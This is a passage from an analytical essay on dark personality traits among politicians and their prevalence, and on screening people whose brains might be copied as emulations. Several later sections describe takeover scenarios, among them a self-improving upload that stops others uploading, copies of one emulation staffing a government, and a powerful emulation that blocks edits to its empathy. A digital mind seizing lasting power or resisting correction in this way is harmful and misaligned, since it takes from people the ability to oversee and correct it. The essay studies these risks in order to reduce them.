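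A questionnaire's average score depends on which statements it includes. Suppose half the statements are mild, with an average answer of 2.5, and half are harsh, with an average of 1.3. Students who answer all of them will average 1.9. If the researchers remove the harsh half, the same students will average 2.5, which is what the German candidates scored. Real questionnaires have similar gaps. On the Short Dark Triad, average scores are about a point higher for Machiavellianism than for psychopathy, and four of the six statements for candidates measure Machiavellianism or narcissism.

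In a group of about 120 German city councillors, scores on the six statements correlated at 0.66 with scores on 55 dark factor statements, according to the supplement. The two scales therefore rank people in a roughly similar order, but a 2.5 on one may not mean the same as a 2.5 on the other, since the correlation would be unchanged if everyone scored a point higher on one scale. Some of the six statements were probably among the 55, which would raise the correlation.

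The researchers could have fairly compared the councillors with the students by using each group's average on the 55 dark factor statements the councillors answered, but the supplement gives only the correlation. The gap of 0.5 to 0.7 points is therefore no evidence that politicians are darker than students. It also can't support the researchers' argument that the candidates' high scores show they answered honestly.

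A second comparison in the paper has a similar problem. Maier and colleagues describe the candidates' average of 2.50 as somewhat lower than the 2.6 that experts had given to leading politicians around the world, but the experts used a scale from 0 to 4. On the candidates' scale from 1 to 5, the experts' figure would be 3.6, so the gap is 1.1 points instead of 0.1. The larger gap still doesn't show that leading politicians are much darker than ordinary candidates, because the candidates rated themselves, and people usually rate themselves more favorably than a panel of political scientists would.

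### Experts' ratings of leading candidates

Prime ministers and presidents rarely fill in personality questionnaires, so Alessandro Nai, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, has asked experts on each country's politics to rate them. After each national election, the experts rate two or three of the main candidates on a shortened version of the Dirty Dozen. *Ripping the public apart?* (Nai, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratings of 91 candidates, including Angela Merkel, Emmanuel Macron, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump, from 40 elections between 2016 and 2021.

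On the scale from 0 to 4, the candidates averaged 2.8 for narcissism, 2.2 for psychopathy and 2.1 for Machiavellianism. The high narcissism score is unsurprising, because one of the statements is that the candidate wants to be admired, and people who don't want admiration seldom run for president. The experts didn't rate ordinary citizens or less prominent politicians in the same way, so the ratings can't show whether leading candidates score higher on these traits than either group.

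The experts often disagreed. For the statement that a candidate uses flattery to succeed, the standard deviation among experts rating the same person averaged 1.04. If their ratings follow a bell curve, two random experts would differ by about 1.2 points on average, on a scale that spans four points. By comparison, the standard deviation between candidates was 0.7 to 0.9 for each trait. Averaging several experts' ratings reduces this noise but doesn't remove a bias that the experts share.

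Politics is the obvious source of such a bias, and surveys of voters described by Smith and colleagues show its effect. Strong Democrats rated Donald Trump's Machiavellianism at 6.50 on average, while strong Republicans rated it at 3.80. In another survey, the two sides were closer on narcissistic traits, with Hillary Clinton's voters putting him in the 99th percentile and his own voters putting him in the 94th. Voters may agree more about narcissism because they can see whether a politician seeks attention but have to infer whether he is scheming.

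Nai and colleagues acknowledge that experts' political leanings affect the ratings. They reran their analysis with ratings adjusted for the average ideology of each group of experts, and again with the experts' characteristics as controls. The results held, and they conclude that the bias should not be overestimated. However, they were testing whether dark candidates are associated with more hostility between parties, and that association can hold even if the ratings are too high or too low. The adjustment also relies on comparing experts of different leanings, which is hard to do if nearly all the political scientists who study a country lean the same way.

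A 2020 study by Nai and Emre Toros, covering 157 candidates in 81 elections, found that experts gave darker ratings to candidates with autocratic leanings than to others. Smith and colleagues report the same for populists. This fits the finding that ordinary citizens have higher dark scores in less democratic countries. However, the experts had watched these leaders govern. A scholar who knows that a president has jailed his opponents will probably rate him as callous, and may well be right, but the rating adds little to what we already know from the jailings. The survey also covers only leaders who stand in elections, so it leaves out absolute monarchs and military rulers.

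The evidence on whether dark traits help candidates win has a similar problem. *The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons* (2019) used expert ratings of 122 candidates in 55 elections. According to Smith and colleagues, a one-point higher psychopathy rating went with a 6% higher vote share, while Machiavellianism made no difference. The experts rated the candidates after the votes were counted, so knowing who had won may have made the winners seem bolder and more ruthless. The German candidates also answered after their elections, but among them the winners were, if anything, slightly less dark.

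### Senators on video

Leanne ten Brinke, one of the researchers behind the democracy study, tried to avoid relying on self-reports or reputations by having trained undergraduates score politicians' behaviour on video. *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate*, which she and three colleagues published in 2015, covered the 151 people who served in the Senate between 1989 and 1998. The scoring took almost a year. Accounts differ on how much footage the undergraduates watched. Maclay (2016), in *Study shows virtues, not vices, lead to more effective political leadership*, describes the first minute of one video per senator, while Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power* gives a total of 502 videos.

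The assistants looked for outward signs of virtues and vices. A loud voice with no stammering counted towards courage, and a slight smile or modest dress towards temperance. A lack of emotion, or a smile at someone else's misfortune, counted towards psychopathy. An expansive posture counted towards Machiavellianism, and saying "I" or "me" counted towards narcissism.

The researchers then measured each senator's influence by how many colleagues co-sponsored his or her bills, leaving out bills with so many co-sponsors that signing was only symbolic. When senators became committee chairs, those who had shown more signs of virtue gained influence, while those who had shown more signs of vice did not. Senators with signs of psychopathy may even have lost influence.

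The study's design is strong because it follows the same senators into a more powerful job, so the result can't simply reflect virtuous senators having been popular all along. The scoring is much weaker. Carey and her colleagues found that narcissists hardly say "I" more often than others, so the word is a poor sign of narcissism. The loud, fluent voice that counted as courage may just be good public speaking, which would help a chair win support regardless of character. Senators also know that they are on camera, and the opening minute of a speech is often a formality. The study's researchers add that the result might have been different in other periods of history.

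The study does not estimate how many senators were psychopathic. The influence it measured also depends on consent, since a senator who treats colleagues badly can't make them sign his bill. A dictator would need willing partners less, and so would a copied mind that could run thousands of copies of itself to do its work.

### Who wants to run

Politicians could have darker traits than the public even if voters preferred kind candidates, because voters can only choose among people willing to run. Several North American studies suggest that these people score slightly higher on dark traits. *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition* (Peterson and Palmer, 2019) found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism were more likely to have political ambitions. Other studies found the same for narcissism, and some also found it for psychopathy. Many of the participants were students, and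 most people who say in a survey that they might like to run never do.

van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues (2025), in *Too honest and humble to run for office?*, went further by asking people whether they had actually run. They surveyed 11,610 adults in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland in 2022. In Canada voters choose between individual candidates in each district, as in the United States. Israelis and the Dutch vote for party lists, a system that might attract less self-promoting people because attention falls mostly on the party leaders.

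The survey measured honesty-humility, one of six traits in a model of personality called HEXACO. It covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed, and people who are low in it tend to be high in what the dark triad traits have in common. The researchers estimated how each outcome changed with honesty-humility, after adjusting for the other five traits, age, sex, income, education and interest in politics:

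| Outcome | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Change from the 25th to the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has thought about running | 38% | 13% | −6 points |
| Feels at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% | −9 points |
| Remembers someone asking them to run | 14% | 6% | −2 points |
| Has run for office | 21% | 2% | −3 points |

Very few people score at either end of the scale, so the last column shows the more typical differences. The link with having run for office was statistically significant in all five countries, so it isn't limited to North America or to elections between individual candidates.

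The first two columns matter more for the question of extreme personalities. The researchers' method uses a logistic (S-shaped) curve. If honesty-humility follows a bell curve, drawing a logistic curve through the two end points gives the lowest-scoring 1% of citizens about a 14% chance of having run for office, compared with about 5% for all citizens. They would then make up about 3% of the people who have run, which is a noticeable over-representation, although most of those who run would still be fairly ordinary. Low honesty-humility is also broader than psychopathy and includes people who are merely vain or greedy.

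Careless answers could have produced part of this result. The 773 people who said they had run are at least 6.7% of the sample, which looks high even if most of them ran for local councils. Someone who clicks at random has an even chance of claiming to have run, and will score about 4 on honesty-humility, well below the average of 5.1. If 5% of the sample did this, they would supply about 290 of the 773. They would also score about 4 on extraversion, where the average was 5. That would fit the survey's finding, which surprised the researchers, that people who had run were slightly less extraverted than others. The researchers discuss fraudulent responses in their supplement, but checks for such responses rarely catch everyone. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole result, since an earlier Canadian study also linked low honesty-humility with political ambition.

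The survey can't show why less honest people are more likely to say that someone has asked them to run. Party recruiters may like them, fail to see through them, or meet them more often because they push themselves forward. Research in the United States has found that people high in empathy are also more likely to have political ambitions and to run, so politics doesn't attract only selfish people.

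At the national level, by contrast, a 2019 study by Gijs Schumacher and Ingo Zettler found that candidates for the Danish parliament rated themselves as more honest and humble than members of the Danish public rated themselves. Van de Wardt and colleagues offer two explanations. Politicians may present themselves too favourably in surveys of politicians, whereas members of the public have less reason to do so in an anonymous survey. Or parties may screen out dishonest people between the local council and the national parliament. These explanations have opposite implications for whether to trust national politicians with more power, and nobody has followed candidates from local to national politics to see which is right.

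### The claim about Washington

A working paper version of *Psychopathy by U.S. state*, by Ryan Murphy of Southern Methodist University, put Washington, D.C. far ahead of the 48 states it ranked. Murphy used only the average Big Five scores of each place's residents and had no data on politicians. Drawing on this paper, the Miami Herald reported in 2018 that the American capital really was full of psychopaths, and another website claimed that 99.9% of the country's politicians were psychopaths. Snopes rejected the 99.9% claim as a misrepresentation of the research.

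The working paper's formula takes a place's average extraversion and subtracts its average neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness. When published in 2019, *Psychopathy by U.S. state* gave extraversion and neuroticism half as much weight, because both are meant to measure boldness. This moved Maine from seventh to second and California from third to tenth. Washington stayed first, but its score fell from 3.48 to 3.02.

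The score of 3.02 is measured in standard deviations between places, and state averages are much closer together than the scores of individual people. If the spread between places were a twentieth of the spread between people, the average Washingtonian would be only 0.15 of the standard deviation between people more psychopathic than the average American. The averages also came from people who chose to take personality tests online. *The personality of U.S. states* describes such samples as diverse but not representative.

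It's doubtful that the formula measures psychopathy. When Washington, D.C., is left out, states with higher scores had less property crime (a correlation of −0.49) and no more murder or other violent crime. They also had more accountants, who are among the least psychopathic workers on Dutton's list. Scores rose with the share of people living in towns and cities, and all of Washington is urban. Murphy suggests that the city's high score could come from either its density or the kind of person drawn to a seat of power.

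Politicians themselves could hardly have affected Washington's average score. The city has about 700,000 residents, while Congress has 535 voting members, many of whom live elsewhere for much of the year. Even if all 535 lived in the city, took the test and scored ten standard deviations above their neighbours, they would raise the average by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

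## The argument that the first emulated people must be low in dark traits

Colleagues, elections and old age all limit what a callous politician can do. An emulation might escape all three. Partly for this reason, Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argued that it would be crucial to screen people for dark traits before copying their brains, especially the first people copied. Most of their essay is about dictators, psychological tests and genetics. Emulation gets a single short passage, but the premises behind it run through the whole essay:

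1. Dark traits are fairly stable, so a faithful copy of someone who has them will have them too, and will probably keep them.
2. The first emulations could have enough power to shape everything that comes after.
3. People high in dark traits tend to do more harm than others when they have power.
4. Some of them want power badly and hide their traits well, so selectors who don't test for the traits may pick one.

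On this argument, whoever chooses the template should test the candidates first. Althaus and Baumann also see an opportunity, because a project that screened everyone it copied could start a population of emulations with far fewer dark personalities than humanity has. They want to exclude people with highly elevated dark traits, which is a more modest aim than finding exceptionally good people. When they discuss genetic selection, they warn that shifting people's traits by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good, since very trusting people are easy to exploit.

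### Bostrom, Hanson and the later essay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar danger in *Existential Risks* (2002), in a scenario where uploading arrives before human-level AI. Engineers could make an upload more intelligent by running it faster or giving it more hardware. Once it was intelligent enough, it might work out how to improve itself, and each improved version would be better at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become far more capable than everyone else and prevent others from uploading. The future would then reflect the preferences of one selfish person.

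Bostrom called this upload "egoistical", a word that also fits many people who are not psychopaths. If an ordinary selfish person could do the damage, excluding psychopaths would not be enough.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a future in which emulations outcompete biological people and come to dominate the economy, and most of them are copies of a small number of unusually productive people. Althaus and Baumann refer to this scenario when they discuss the power of the first emulations, but they admit in a footnote that competition could bring malevolence back even if none of the first emulations had it. The first template matters more if one emulation gets far ahead of everyone else, as in Bostrom's scenario, than if thousands of rivals can enter the market later.

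Althaus returned to the subject in *What is malevolence?*, written with Chi and Clare. The essay, which cites work from as late as 2024, is mainly about people who might control advanced AI, but its reasoning also applies to templates. It argues that the risk would be large enough to matter even if those people were only as malevolent as the general population. Althaus, Chi and Clare expect them to be more malevolent, because dark traits may help people gain and keep power.

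The evidence that dark traits help people gain power is mixed, but the argument from ordinary rates doesn't depend on it. It requires only that some people are high in these traits and that choosing one of them would be very harmful, so a low prevalence figure can't easily refute it. But the argument supports concern whether the rate of psychopathy is 0.1% or 4.5%, the essay's preferred pooled estimate. To decide how much to spend on screening, a project's staff would need to know which rate is closer to the truth.

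### Stability and heritability

As evidence that these traits are stable, Althaus and Baumann cite a 2007 study by Jelena Obradović and colleagues, which followed boys from childhood into adolescence and so is weak evidence about adults. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, a review by Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo, also describes psychopathic traits as relatively stable throughout life. Stability in this research usually means that people keep their rank among their peers. The most callous boy in a class tends to become one of the more callous men, even if the whole class becomes less callous. Individuals can still change a good deal, as some narcissistic patients do within a few years.

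Althaus and Baumann also cite heritability research, which finds that genes account for roughly 30% to 50% of the differences between adults' personalities and the environment that siblings share accounts for 5% to 25%. The remaining 35% to 55% comes from other sources, including chance events and measurement error. These figures matter for their proposals about genetic selection, but hardly at all for emulation, because a brain scan copies the adult and would copy callousness whether it came from genes or a violent childhood.

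Choosing a person low in dark traits helps only if the copy stays that way, and no study of living people can show whether it would. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, while psychological studies have followed people for a lifetime at most. The copy also has to be accurate. Damage to the front of the brain can make a considerate person callous and reckless, and copying errors might have a similar effect.

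### Controlled and impulsive callousness

Researchers call the interpersonal and emotional half of the PCL-R Factor 1 and the impulsive and antisocial half Factor 2. Althaus and Baumann think that people high on Factor 1 and low on Factor 2 are probably more dangerous than people high on both. An impulsive person gets into fights, loses jobs and goes to prison, while a patient one can seem kind until he has power.

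The patient person would rarely get a diagnosis, because he would have no reason to seek help and would have enough self-control to stay out of prison. The checklists would also miss him, just as they miss the careful, law-abiding man who scores 12 on the short version. If Althaus and Baumann are right, prevalence figures based on diagnoses or checklist scores leave out many of the people who matter most.

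Their claim is plausible, but most research on psychopathy and harm was not designed to test it. Gillespie and colleagues combined existing meta-analyses in an umbrella review covering about 77,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.28 between psychopathy and dangerousness. Dangerousness meant reoffending, violence in institutions, and aggression measured by questionnaires or laboratory tests. The correlation is fairly strong by the standards of psychology, but it leaves 92% of the variation in dangerousness unexplained.

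The correlation was higher for questionnaires (0.34) than for clinical ratings (0.21), possibly because people who rated their own psychopathy often rated their own aggression too. Psychopathy measures that count past offences also inflate the link. The review is still good evidence that people high in psychopathy do more harm on average. Gillespie and colleagues had planned to compare psychopathy's two factors, but too few of the meta-analyses reported them separately, so the review can't show which part of psychopathy is responsible.

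Studies of the separate components of psychopathy give mixed results. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* found that a history of aggression was most strongly linked to the lifestyle and antisocial items and not significantly linked to the interpersonal ones. This seems to count against Althaus and Baumann, but the antisocial items partly measure the same behaviour as the history of aggression. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms* summarises meta-analytic findings that interpersonal traits such as charm and manipulation matter more for planned violence, while antisocial traits matter more for violence in anger.

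*The Role of Psychopathy in Subtypes of Aggression and Gun Violence* reports mixed results from a high-risk community sample of people with violent injuries. Interpersonal traits predicted planned aggression, as expected, but so did antisocial traits. Callousness predicted aggression in anger, which doesn't fit the idea of psychopaths as cold and calculating. Interpersonal traits didn't predict either kind of gun violence.

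Research on couples gives the claim more support. According to *Toxic Relationships*, callousness is the part of psychopathy most consistently linked to violence against a partner. *Psychopathic Traits and Psychological Violence in Intimate Partner Relationships* describes studies in which people high on Factor 1 controlled, manipulated or intimidated their partners. Much of this behaviour never leads to an arrest, so research on reoffending misses it. A powerful emulation would probably be more like a domineering husband than a prisoner who starts fights.

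Nobody has compared controlled and impulsive psychopaths who were given equal power. The closest evidence is Kranefeld's research on managers, in which meanness was associated with worse team performance when the manager had a lot of power. *What is malevolence?* lists as an open question whether many people are very callous but not impulsive. Such people may be rare, since callousness and impulsivity tend to occur together.

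Althaus and Baumann describe the most dangerous people as intelligent as well as self-controlled. Cleckley thought psychopaths were usually cleverer than average, but *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* reports that later research has not convincingly shown any such difference. Even if there is none, a project would probably want to copy someone clever, so any callous people on its shortlist would be clever too.

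Impulsiveness may also deserve more attention than they give it. Elsewhere they warn that malevolent people take more risks and might ignore warning signs while developing powerful AI. Police and employers stop many impulsive people before they can do much damage, but might be unable to stop an emulation with great power.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Psychopathic people seem to know what other people consider wrong. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld as finding that psychopathic people's moral reasoning differs only modestly from other people's. In a 2010 experiment, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people, and all three groups judged them in much the same way. The researchers concluded, in their paper's title, that psychopaths know right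 from wrong but don't care.

An interview about ethics would therefore be a poor way to screen templates. A callous candidate could give good answers, and even believe them, but behave differently when doing the right thing meant giving something up. This is also a problem for using an emulation as a reference point for human values, because a copy of a callous person could describe those values accurately without wanting to act on them.

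Guy Kahane and colleagues did report one difference in judgement in 2018: people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to endorse harming some people for a greater good. But endorsing such harm doesn't by itself identify a psychopath. One person might sacrifice a stranger to save five others because he cares deeply about all six, and another because he doesn't mind hurting the stranger. If they had power over real people, the first would look hard for a way to avoid the sacrifice.

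### Ideology, circumstances and hindsight

Some critics think that personality explains little about the worst events in history. Althaus and Baumann accept that extreme ideologies have plausibly done far more damage than the personalities of individual leaders. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later essay that Althaus co-wrote, attributes 69% of deaths from intentional mass violence since 1800, or 174 million, to fanatical groups and governments. It defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. The essay acknowledges that its classifications involve a lot of judgement.

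Althaus and Baumann reply that many people already work against dangerous ideologies, so personality is the more neglected problem. This may be a good reason for a charity to fund personality research, but it is irrelevant to someone choosing a template. They also point out that people high in dark traits are drawn to extreme ideologies, although they concede that an ideology could make its followers more malevolent.

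Their best reply is that leaders with the same ideology behave differently. Khrushchev and Gorbachev were Marxist-Leninists like Stalin but did much less harm. However, this comparison doesn't isolate personality, because Khrushchev also had less power than Stalin, and his colleagues removed him in 1964.

A study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), which Althaus and Baumann cite, gives stronger evidence that individuals matter. It examined how economic growth changed after national leaders died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth often changed after the death of an autocrat, but much less after the death of a democratic leader. The study didn't measure personality, so it can't show that dark traits mattered. It suggests that the choice of person matters more when that person faces few constraints, and a very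 powerful emulation would be an extreme case of this.

In the LessWrong discussion of *What is malevolence?*, a commenter argued that most people become much worse when nobody can punish them, citing colonialism. Althaus agreed that power corrupts but replied that individuals still made a difference. Under the personal rule of King Leopold II of Belgium, soldiers in the Congo cut off the hands of workers who missed their rubber quotas. William Bentinck, a British governor in India, banned the burning of widows. The commenter answered that tens of millions had died in famines under British rule in India.

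Both may be right, since a humane governor can run an exploitative system. The commenter's view is more worrying for emulation. If nearly everyone behaves badly once nobody can punish them, no template is safe, and screening can't replace limits on what the emulation can do.

The choice of examples is another weakness. Althaus and Baumann begin with Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who are famous for the harm they did. To find out whether dark traits cause such harm, we would also have to count cruel leaders who did little harm and kind ones who did a lot. Historians may also notice cruelty more readily in leaders whose rule ended in disaster, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge in a footnote. They name several autocrats who did better, including Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius, but these examples are also selected by outcome.

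A fairer test would include every holder of an office. Althaus and Baumann cite one by Gallagher and Allen (2014), who found that more altruistic American presidents were less likely to use military force. Even here, hindsight may have affected the ratings. Althaus and Baumann are only "somewhat confident" that malevolent leaders increase wider risks such as war and extremism, which seems about right.

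### Sincere aims, terrible values and labels

Dark traits can coexist with a sincere wish to improve the world. *What is malevolence?* gives the example of Stalin, who risked prison and exile for communism when the revolution seemed unlikely to succeed. Some people are communal narcissists, who take pride in being exceptionally caring. One questionnaire for this trait asks people whether they are the most altruistic person they know.

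A dark personality can be dangerous even in someone whose goals are good. Sincere goals can make such a person more dangerous, because he may think that anyone who opposes him is standing in the way of a better world. They also make him harder to detect. The American cult leader Amy Carlson mostly believed that she was God, and broke down in front of her followers on one of the rare occasions when she admitted that she wasn't. On most days, she would probably have passed a test for deliberate lying.

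People low in dark traits can also have terrible values. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in six or more countries. The survey counted people who agreed that we should create hell if it doesn't exist, said evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. The share who gave all three answers was 11% to 14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These rates are rough, because the samples averaged no more than about 180 people per country. But they are so far above the checklist rates of psychopathy that most of these people were probably not psychopaths, and many may be kind to everyone they meet.

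Screening for dark traits would therefore leave a serious risk. A project could also ask candidates about their beliefs, but someone would have to decide which beliefs disqualify a person. A commenter discussing *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that confident worldviews whose followers see themselves as rational and benevolent can also be dangerous. Selectors who held such a worldview would probably regard a candidate who shared it as sensible.

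Screening can also harm the people who take the test. Althaus and Baumann worry that governments could use a test for malevolence to brand their opponents as psychopaths, and that it might unfairly penalise people for traits they can't change. They reply to the second worry that intrusive checks are acceptable when the stakes are high. Applicants for top-secret clearance in the United States already let investigators question their former spouses and read their psychiatric records. This is a fair reply for templates, since nobody has a right to be copied and given great power, but it doesn't stop a government from misusing the test.

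Kenneth Diao's *Reimagining malevolence* (2024) discusses a proposal to replace words such as "dark" and "malevolent" with more neutral ones, partly out of compassion for the people labelled this way. Diao sympathises with it but doesn't fully accept it. *What is malevolence?* gives a practical reason for avoiding harsh labels. If calling someone malevolent condemns him completely, colleagues will hesitate to raise a suspicion, and people will hide faults they might otherwise admit. A selection panel would learn more if a referee could say, without seeming to denounce a candidate, that he had a 30% chance of being seriously callous.

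### What copying changes

If an emulation staffed a government with copies of itself, there would be no human officials to refuse its orders. All the copies would start with the same values and blind spots, so a callous template would produce callous officials at every level. The copies might not stay united, though, because a narcissist who thinks he is uniquely great might resent working for a copy who thinks the same of himself.

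Death has also limited how long any tyrant can rule. Soviet policy softened within months of Stalin's death in 1953. Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had been able to upload himself and stay in power indefinitely. An emulation wouldn't age, and a backup could replace it if someone deleted it. A tyranny that would last 30 years under a human ruler might therefore be permanent under an emulated one.

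Editing an emulation could make the choice of template matter less. Althaus and Baumann note that no established treatment exists for malevolent traits in living people. Engineers who understood an emulated brain well enough might be able to strengthen its empathy, and some people high in dark traits dislike having them and might agree to the change. Others see empathy as a weakness and would refuse. An emulation that already had great power could block the change, so engineers would have to make it before giving the emulation any power.

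The same tools would also let someone make a kind emulation callous. A company might remove an emulation's guilt to make it work faster, or the emulation might remove its own guilt under pressure from competitors. Choosing the template carefully would give little protection unless someone also controlled who could edit the copies.

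## The chance of choosing a bad template

If a project chose one adult at random and copied that person's brain, its chance of copying a psychopath would equal the rate of psychopathy in the group it drew from. Estimates of that rate include 0.2% for the American community sample, 1.2% for the pooled studies that used Hare's checklists, and 4.5% for the pooled studies with all instruments. These estimates come from different groups and use different definitions, so the range isn't a margin of error around one true number. A project could reasonably assume 1.2% for the public. For an ambitious group, it could assume 3.9%, the rate Babiak found among managers.

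A lottery is a useful benchmark for other ways of filling a position of great power. Althaus and Baumann point out in a footnote that when a country fills its offices by lot or by inheritance, the people in power are as likely to be malevolent as everyone else. The risk could be higher under fierce competition and lower under a good selection procedure.

### Several traits and several people

A project would also want to avoid people with narcissistic personality disorder (NPD), which has a pooled prevalence of 1.9%. The chance of choosing someone with psychopathy, NPD or both would be 1.9% if every psychopath also had NPD, and 3.1%, the sum of the two rates, if nobody had both. The true figure is probably near the top of this range, because even correlated traits overlap less at the extremes than one might expect. If both traits followed bell curves and correlated at 0.5, about a fifth of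 psychopaths would also have NPD, and the chance would be 2.9%. Machiavellianism and sadism can't be included because neither has an agreed cut-off.

Copying more people raises the chance that at least one of them is a psychopath. If the rate is p and each choice is independent, the chance that n templates include at least one psychopath is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Rate in the group | 1 template | 10 templates | 100 templates |
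|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1.2% | 1.2% | 11% | 70% |
| 3.9% | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |

The choices might not be independent. If one easily charmed interviewer approved all ten people, bad choices would tend to occur together. The chance of at least one psychopath would then be lower than in the table, but the chance of several would be higher.

### Who would volunteer

Real candidates wouldn't be chosen at random. A billionaire might pay to be copied, the founders of an emulation company might choose themselves, and others might volunteer because they want to live forever or run the world. For technology founders, the closest available figures on dark traits are the doubtful ones for managers and chief executives, but there is some direct evidence on people who like the idea of uploading.

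In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) gave 1,007 English-speaking adults a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy his mind to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up in the computer. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism (a correlation of 0.18) or psychopathy (0.15) were more likely to think he had acted morally. Narcissism had almost no correlation with this judgment (−0.01).

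The researchers had predicted that psychopathy would be linked to approval, but that link did not hold up when they changed their statistical model. They then tried Machiavellianism, which held up better. They suggest that impulsive people want quick rewards, whereas strategists are drawn to a technology that might bring power in the long run. This is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the data, so it needs testing on new people. Approving of the scientist's choice also doesn't mean wanting to make it, since someone who would hate to live in a computer may still think the scientist was free to do so.

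Elena Schönthaler and colleagues came closer to measuring who would volunteer by asking 450 people how likely they would be to use five methods of improving their minds, including uploading. *Dark personality traits linked to a greater desire to enhance oneself* (Dolan, 2022) reports that people high in dark traits were more willing and that agreeable, conscientious people were less so, but the links were weak. *Human enhancement and personality* (Grinschgl, Tawakol and Neubauer, 2022) found no link for uploading. Its 199 participants, mostly students, listed the consequences of being able to upload a brain, and raters judged how positive each answer was. Psychopathy correlated with positive answers at only 0.04. In a sample of that size, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.18, so the result doesn't contradict the 0.15.

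Even a weak correlation between interest in uploading and psychopathy would make psychopaths more common among the people most interested. If both traits followed bell curves and correlated at 0.15, and 1.2% of the public were psychopaths, the rate would be 2.2% among the most interested 10% of people and 3.0% among the most interested 1%. Volunteers from these groups would be two to three times as likely as other people to be psychopaths, but nearly all of them would not be psychopaths.

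Many people probably have more ordinary reasons for liking the idea. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) studied the same 1,007 people and found that approval averaged 4.6 out of 7 among those who thought death was the end and 3.9 among those who believed in an afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered in the wider universe approved less (−0.19), a link about as strong as the one with Machiavellianism. Grandiose people presumably feel that their lives matter a great deal, which may help explain why narcissists were no keener than anyone else.

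Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what people would do. One example is cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) found that 6% of 1,487 American internet users had decided to be frozen. The same share of all American adults would be about 15 million people, but only about 2,500 people in the world had signed up in 2016, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*. The people who act on such an interest may be quite different from the much larger group who express it.

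Cryonicists are probably the nearest thing to a population of would-be uploaders. The Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We’ve Learned About Cryonicists* describes a survey of 244 people involved in cryonics, 55% of whom had fully signed up. Their average age was 43, and almost a third of their degrees were in computer science. Most were fairly satisfied with their lives and didn't seem especially afraid of death. The society's account gives no results for dark traits. The society also promotes cryonics, and the respondents came largely from online groups.

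About 85% of the cryonicists in the survey were men. At the pooled rates of 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women, a group that is 85% male would have a prevalence of 7.2%, compared with 5.4% for a group that is half male. If would-be uploaders were as heavily male as cryonicists, that alone would raise their rate by about a third. Would-be uploaders might also come from a very small circle. In 2016, almost 2% of everyone in the world who had signed up for cryonics or was finishing the paperwork answered a survey of the web forum LessWrong. The rate of dark traits in such a circle could be well above or below the public's.

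### Choosing people for what they have done

A project could also seek out unusually kind people instead of taking volunteers. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists*, studied 347 people who had taken a serious risk or made a serious sacrifice to help someone else. They included 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, 27 who had won a medal for risking their lives in a rescue, and 53 humanitarian aid workers. High honesty-humility best distinguished them from 207 ordinary adults. Five of the six groups scored higher on it, and the exception was the liver donors, a group of only 12.

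Rhoads and colleagues also measured how much people care about those who are not close to them. Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them and chose between keeping money and giving it up for the person at a particular place on the list. The amount they would give up, v, follows the formula v = V₀ / (1 + kN), where N is the person's place on the list, V₀ is roughly the amount for the closest person, and k is how quickly the amount falls with distance. With a V₀ of $85 and a k of 0.05, a participant would give up $14 for the 100th person, or $38 if k were a quarter as large. People who had given a kidney to a stranger had a k about a quarter of the comparison group's, though the uncertainty range is about a tenth to two thirds.

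These are differences in averages, so they don't show that none of the donors was callous. But a lower average should make extreme scores much rarer. If dark traits follow a bell curve and 1.2% of the public score above the cutoff, the rate would be 0.3% in a group whose average is half a standard deviation lower and 3.9% in a group whose average is half a standard deviation higher. Half a standard deviation is only an illustration, but with differences of that size, where a project looks for candidates could change the risk by a factor of 13 before anyone takes a test.

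Donating a kidney is good evidence of kindness partly because donors get so little in return. If it became a way to gain great power, people who wanted power would start donating kidneys. A project would therefore have to count only what candidates did before anyone knew it would be rewarded. It also shouldn't rely on intuition about who seems kind. Rhoads and colleagues asked two samples of Americans, 409 people in all, to predict what such altruists are like, and neither sample predicted the pattern the researchers found.

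### What a test would change

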